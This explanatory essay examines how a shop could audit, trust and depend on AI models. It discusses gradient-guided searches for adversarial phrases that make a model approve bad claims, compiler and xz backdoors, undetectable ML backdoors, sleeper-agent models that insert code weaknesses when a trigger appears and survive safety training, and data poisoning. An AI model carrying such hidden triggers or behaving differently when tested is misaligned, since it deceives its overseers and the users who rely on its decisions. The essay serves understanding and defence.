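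Suppose an auditor wants to know whether adding a 20-token phrase to a worthless claim could make the shop's model approve it. If the model has 50,000 possible tokens, there are about a million ways to change one token of the phrase. An auditor who can only query the model has to try them one at a time. With the weights, a single calculation gives a rough estimate of how much each change would help, so the auditor can try the most promising few hundred, keep the best and repeat. The auditor can also use the weights to train the model a little further, which may reveal an ability it doesn't show in ordinary tests.

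Neither of these methods requires the auditor to understand the network, so inside access is useful even if nobody can interpret what is there. Interpretability tools can provide more leads, but they aren't essential.

Suppliers have reasons to refuse audits. Model weights are expensive to produce but fit on a few disks, and they could reach a competitor or a hostile government through theft or an auditor's carelessness. Training data and design details are trade secrets, and records of use may contain customers' private conversations. Supporting an audit takes engineers away from other work, and a critical report may be used as evidence in court.

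The risk of theft is serious, but it mostly affects how auditors get access. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work at the supplier's offices or through an interface that runs calculations on the weights without handing them over. Financial auditors already see confidential records under similar conditions. OpenAI let outside investigators work on its premises after the Hugging Face attack, so such arrangements are feasible. The Commission's rules require its own experts to protect business secrets. When the Commission judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with suppliers over at least the previous year. A supplier's wish to avoid an embarrassing report is a much weaker reason to refuse access than the risk of theft.

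Sometimes only the supplier can make a check. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Because the model wasn't public, outsiders could have made this check only if invited. The dropped release is some evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. But outsiders can't see the results for every model that passed, or know how firmly OpenAI will apply its standards when a delay would cost more.

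### Clean source code and a corrupted compiler

Auditors and suppliers may also face deliberate tampering with the system. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that reading the source code can fail to reveal it.

Thompson imagined a compiler with two secret additions. The first recognises the program that checks passwords and adds an extra password that the attacker knows. The second recognises the source code of the compiler itself and puts both additions into the new version. The attacker compiles this source code once and then deletes the additions from it. Anyone who reads the source code of either program now finds nothing wrong, but the compiled compiler still puts both additions into every new version of itself that it compiles. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

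David A. Wheeler published a way to detect this in 2005, using a second, independent compiler. Let *s* be the source code of the suspect compiler, *A* the file that people actually run, and *T* the second compiler. If *X*(*s*) is the file that compiler *X* produces from *s*, the test takes two steps:

B = T(s)

C = B(s)

*B* contains different instructions from *A* because a different compiler produced it. But if *A* faithfully implements its source code, *B* implements the same code, and the two should translate any program in the same way. *A* would also produce an exact copy of itself from *s*, so *C* should match *A* bit for bit. If it doesn't, either *A* contains something that isn't in its source code or something else varied during the process. The test would miss the attack only if *T* contained matching malicious code. Wheeler later used the method on GCC.

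This only works if the compiler is deterministic. The same is true of reproducible builds, in which several people compile a program separately and compare the results. Developers first have to remove harmless differences, such as the date that many tools write into a file. If everyone then gets the same file, an attacker could have tampered with it only by corrupting all their computers in the same way. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, now does this for most of its packages.

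These methods show that a program matches its source code, but somebody still has to check that the source code isn't malicious. In 2024, an attacker nearly got a backdoor onto a large share of the world's Linux servers. Using the name Jia Tan, the attacker had spent more than two years doing useful work on xz, a small program for compressing files, and had become one of its maintainers. New versions of xz then included hidden code that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many servers without logging in.

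Much of this code was in files that looked like test data. A script that activated it was in the official download but not in the public record of changes that developers normally read. Reproducible builds alone would not have revealed the backdoor, because everyone who compiled the official download would have produced the same corrupted program. Comparing the download with the public record would have revealed the extra script, but nobody had done that.

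Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by chance in March 2024. While measuring PostgreSQL's speed, Freund noticed that logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should and using too much processor time. Freund traced the delay to xz and published the finding before the corrupted versions had reached most servers. Nobody should count on this kind of luck, but once Freund had a clue, he could find the responsible file with ordinary tools, and other people took the code apart and removed it within days.

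### Faults planted in a model

Neither Wheeler's test nor a reproducible build is possible with a downloaded model. A post on the blog inkdroid acknowledges that downloading a model feels much like downloading the Python interpreter, since hardly anyone reads either file. But anyone can rebuild Python from its source code and debug it. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training code, which suppliers rarely publish in full. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the official definition of open source AI requires. The report does mention a Swiss consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

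Even with everything published, repeating the training could cost millions, and rounding differences would normally produce different weights. The shop can verify that it has downloaded exactly the file the supplier published, but not that the file came from honest training.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that testing can't always find a deliberate fault. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest firm to train a model for loan decisions. The model works normally, except that it approves any application whose tiny details contain a valid digital signature, a number that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

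Suppose a random application has one chance in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, of containing a valid signature. A bank that had tested a billion applications a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ and almost certainly found nothing. Studying earlier valid signatures wouldn't help either, because a signature for one application doesn't work for another. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures, and online banking relies on the same assumption.

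Someone with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, so Goldwasser and colleagues proved a second result for certain simple kinds of network. In this case, the firm tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and no efficient method can distinguish the tampered network from one trained honestly, even with all the weights and training data. This proof also depends on cryptographic assumptions, and it doesn't cover modern language models.

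In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues designed a fault for the type of network that language models use, and argued that nobody without the key could trigger it, even with full access to the weights. An engineer might still notice the fault's unusual structure without being able to trigger it.

Less sophisticated faults can also survive a supplier's efforts to remove them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and some of it taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. Anthropic researchers later built a simple classifier that used the models' activations to detect almost every case in which the models were about to misbehave, and they didn't need examples of the trigger to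 build it. The result is encouraging, but nobody had designed those models to defeat such a classifier.

An honest supplier can also end up with a planted fault, because much of the training text comes from the public internet. Researchers from Anthropic, the British AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The number stayed roughly the same for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the larger ones were trained on far more text. It isn't clear whether more complicated faults would be as easy to plant.

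People can sometimes remove a fault without finding it. Goldwasser and another group of colleagues studied this in 2024 for problems with a convenient mathematical structure. In the simplest case, the correct function *f* is linear, so for any random *r*

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The user gives the model *x* + *r* and *r* separately, instead of *x*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the user chooses *r* suitably, each input alone looks random, so a trigger hidden in *x* never reaches the model. Refund decisions don't have this structure, and adding two customers' messages together makes no sense. The shop could do something roughly similar by having an employee enter the facts of each claim on a form, so the model never sees the customer's wording. This would remove many possible triggers, but not one hidden in the facts themselves, such as an unusual combination of price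 and date.

None of this shows that anyone has planted such a fault in a widely used model, but it means a clean test result can't rule one out. The risk is easier to manage when a model only writes the refund program, because a programmer can read the code. The shop could also have a model from an unrelated supplier review the code, much as Wheeler used a second compiler, though that model could miss a well-disguised fault.

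## What dependence costs when a tool fails or is withdrawn

When a tool fails or its supplier withdraws it, the disruption depends mainly on whether people can manage without it, whether or not they understood it. If a shop uses a language model to sort complaints by topic, nobody there may know how the model does it, but an employee could replace it the same afternoon by adding a menu of topics to the complaint form. The shop's stock program could take a year to replace, even if it were written in clear, simple code, if the staff had connected the tills, the warehouse and the tax returns to it over ten years.

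Opacity and dependence are separate problems. Dependence becomes harmful when no substitute is ready, when people have lost the skill to do the work themselves, or when the tool fails for everyone at once. Each of these makes the others worse. If a shop uses a language model to decide refunds and the model fails, the shop can hire temporary clerks, unless every other shop has lost the same model and few people still know how to decide a refund.

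### One faulty file

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it released a routine configuration update that caused a worldwide outage, as its report *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) acknowledges. The update contained a rule that used 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

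TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. But many of them were in hospitals and airlines, which couldn't work normally without them. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in under an hour and a half. By then, many machines couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand.

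Engineers understood the CrowdStrike failure very well. They added the missing check on 25 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), and about 99% of the company's usual Windows installations were online again by 29 July. Being able to inspect the software helped them repair it, but it didn't help passengers whose flights had already been cancelled. The damage was large because thousands of organisations had installed the same file on the same day.

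A firm can't discover from its own record the risk that many firms will lose their tools at once. Suppose 1,000 shops each lose their refund system for one day a year. If the days are unrelated, about three shops are without it on a typical day. If all 1,000 lose it on the same day, there may not be enough technicians or temporary clerks for them all, even though each shop's system is just as reliable as in the first case.

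TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike now releases such updates to one group of customers at a time. This precaution doesn't require anyone to understand the fault in advance, so suppliers of language models can use it too.

### Different models, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes, so shops that use different models to avoid sharing a single faulty update could still share errors. The study analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another set of 14,042. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong.

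In the larger group of models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller group, where each question had only three wrong answers, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when from different companies. If that pattern continues, better models will be less useful as checks on each other.

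Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and the answer key may occasionally be wrong. So the figures don't measure exactly how often models share a misconception. Still, tempting wrong answers are the kind of mistake a second model is supposed to catch.

Later evidence supports this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time but made unrelated errors, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

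The effect on the shop depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first one is:

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, if the first is wrong)

Suppose two models decide every claim, each gets 3% wrong, and an employee decides the claims on which they disagree. The table shows the results for 10,000 claims in two cases, where either the models' errors are unrelated or the second model is also wrong on 40% of the claims the first gets wrong.

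| | Unrelated errors | 40% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| First model's mistakes | 300 | 300 |
| Mistakes the second model shares | 9 | 120 |
| Mistakes the employee gets a chance to correct | 291 | 180 |
| All claims sent to the employee | 582 | 360 |

With the overlap, the second model still exposes most of the first one's mistakes, so it may be worth paying for. But 13 times as many mistakes get through as the shop would expect if the models' errors were unrelated. The models also disagree less often, which the staff could easily mistake for accuracy. I chose the 40% for illustration. To find the real figure, employees would have to check some of the claims the models agree on.

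Using one model to grade another's answers has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

Shared errors also make it less useful for people to try somewhere else. The researchers had 20 models rate CVs and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, an applicant would have only a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of getting no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, so this doesn't measure unfair rejections. But an applicant whom one model misjudges has a worse chance at the next firm than if the models' errors were independent.

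### What happens to doctors' skills

A shop can fall back on its employees only if they can still do the work. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in colonoscopies performed without AI during the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

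This detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers didn't randomly assign patients or doctors, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the centres. The study gives a reason to worry about lost skill, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

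*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway after researchers removed their AI tool. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after the doctors' use of AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the apparent gain from before to after disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy.

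The Norwegian trial wasn't randomised either, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, its estimates are compatible with a change in the odds of finding a polyp between a 24% fall and a 12% rise. The Polish study's adjusted estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. A lasting loss of that size seems unlikely in Norway, although one study measured polyps and the other adenomas.

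Both results may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that people may regain any lost skill after they stop using AI. If so, a sudden outage could be more dangerous than a planned withdrawal, because people would have to work unaided before they had time to readjust.

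### Learning to program with an assistant

People may also never learn a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. All knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at the same time. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that kept counting while other functions ran, and then took a quiz without AI.

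The programmers with AI scored about 4 points lower out of 27 on average, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. They weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap was on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI had met more errors during the tasks and probably learned from having to solve them on their own.

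The assistant didn't have the same effect on everyone. The four people who had it write all the code finished in about 20 minutes and scored 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. This suggests people can use AI without learning less, but the groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the second group may have been keener to learn.

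Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy studies. But the study covers learning one new library in about an hour, not losing a skill after years of practice. The programmers had no reason to expect they would ever use Trio again, and they were told to finish as fast as they could. The assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more, because people have to think less about what to ask, but they didn't test this. The study doesn't prove that AI makes people slower, and Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions the popular conclusion that it proves AI makes them slower and dumber.

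*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in other experiments, too, people often perform better with AI but no better, or worse, when they later work alone. The effect varies a lot with how people use the AI. Companies' usage data can show how much work people get done with it, but not what they could do without it, so nobody knows yet how much skill is being lost across whole professions.

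### Did compilers do the same?

Compilers made it rare for programmers to know assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions, and few people think this was a mistake. Defenders of AI tools can fairly argue that losing a skill isn't always a problem. It depends on whether anyone still has to work at the lower level.

If a C program pays the wrong refund, the fault is nearly always in the C code, where the programmer can fix it. Somebody still has to read assembly when the compiler is at fault, or when the compiled code's running time reveals a secret. But a few specialists can do this for everybody, because so many people use the same compilers.

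By contrast, if the refund program that a coding model wrote pays the couple twice, the employee can't find the fault by rereading her English request. Only this shop uses the program, so no outside specialists maintain it, and the shop still needs a person or another model that can debug the code. Another model can now often do this, but it may overlook the same thing as the first.

Reading Java might become as specialised a skill as reading assembly if the shop wrote a formal specification and a tool reliably proved that each generated program met it. The staff would then need to be good at writing specifications. Medicine differs because a doctor whose AI system breaks down still has to examine the patient.

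### When the supplier retires a model

Hosted models don't last long. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and retired it 14 months later, on 30 November 2026. The company has promised to keep the weights of its public models for as long as it exists, but customers can't use a model that is only stored. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

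OpenAI normally promises six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, but in October 2026 it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months. A developer on OpenAI's community forum complained that this was "without required notice", though OpenAI's policy allows less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Customers also lose any versions they have fine-tuned when the original model is withdrawn. A shop that had trained GPT-4.1 on its own claims could not train a successor through the same service after 6 January 2027, when OpenAI will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs.

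If the shop uses an ordinary hosted model, a programmer may be able to switch to the replacement in minutes by changing the model's name in the code. Finding out whether the replacement decides claims as well as the old model takes much longer. A month-long trial comparing it with employees would use up half of Anthropic's notice period, and the shop might have to repeat the trial every year or so. Renting a model brings this repeated work, though it is more predictable than the unannounced changes that some hosted models undergo.

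A new model can also score higher on every test without being a substitute for the old one. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025, restored it after complaints, and retired it there in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had needed more time to move their creative work. Fortune (2026) estimated that 100,000 people still used the model every day, and some of them felt its successor lacked the qualities they valued.

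Replacing a database takes more work than replacing a language model, but the result is easier to check. To move from PostgreSQL to Oracle, the shop would have to convert its records and rewrite some of its queries. Guarantees with the same name can also differ. Oracle's Serializable level works from a snapshot, much like PostgreSQL's Repeatable Read, so the double refund could return. But a programmer can learn about this difference from the documentation before the move, and a short program can check afterwards that every record arrived.

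The shop also has more control over when to move off a database it runs itself. When PostgreSQL's developers stop supporting a version, the shop's copy keeps working, though without new security fixes. The Windows 10 operating system likewise kept working after Microsoft ended its regular support in October 2025. Running old software gets riskier with time, but the owner can choose a quiet month for the move.

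### Open weights as insurance

A firm that downloads an open-weight model has similar control. Yet on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American firms were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). They compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which had taken years to remove and which Congress had funded a $5 billion programme to replace.

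The warning that replacement could take years rests mainly on a comparison with network equipment. For AI models themselves, the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026) says that replacement "can take months of work", and one of its examples supports this shorter estimate. The delivery company DoorDash thought it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, but could stop using most of the others almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

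Removing the models from the whole economy could still take years, because many firms may not know they have them. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer identified it. A Cursor customer could have mistaken another Moonshot model for an independent alternative. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. This would help whatever country the models came from.

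Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States and has no commercial agreement with the Chinese developers. One of the models helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. If Alibaba changed its terms for future versions, Airbnb could keep using the ones it had downloaded. Open weights therefore protect users if a supplier withdraws a model, but not if a government bans it. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, and a contractor would have to comply even if it had already downloaded the model.

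The shop could use a hosted model for everyday work and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. It might not lose much ability, since Mozilla estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones. But the shop would need a server to run the fallback, someone who could operate it, and results from testing it on recent claims. Without these, the fallback might be of little use when the hosted model failed. It might also share many of the hosted model's mistakes, so it would protect the shop better against an outage than against a wrong decision.

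Keeping the weights doesn't make the model easier to understand, and any fault someone had planted in it would remain. A permanent copy would protect the staff from losing access to the model, but it wouldn't help if they later found the model unsuitable for deciding refunds.
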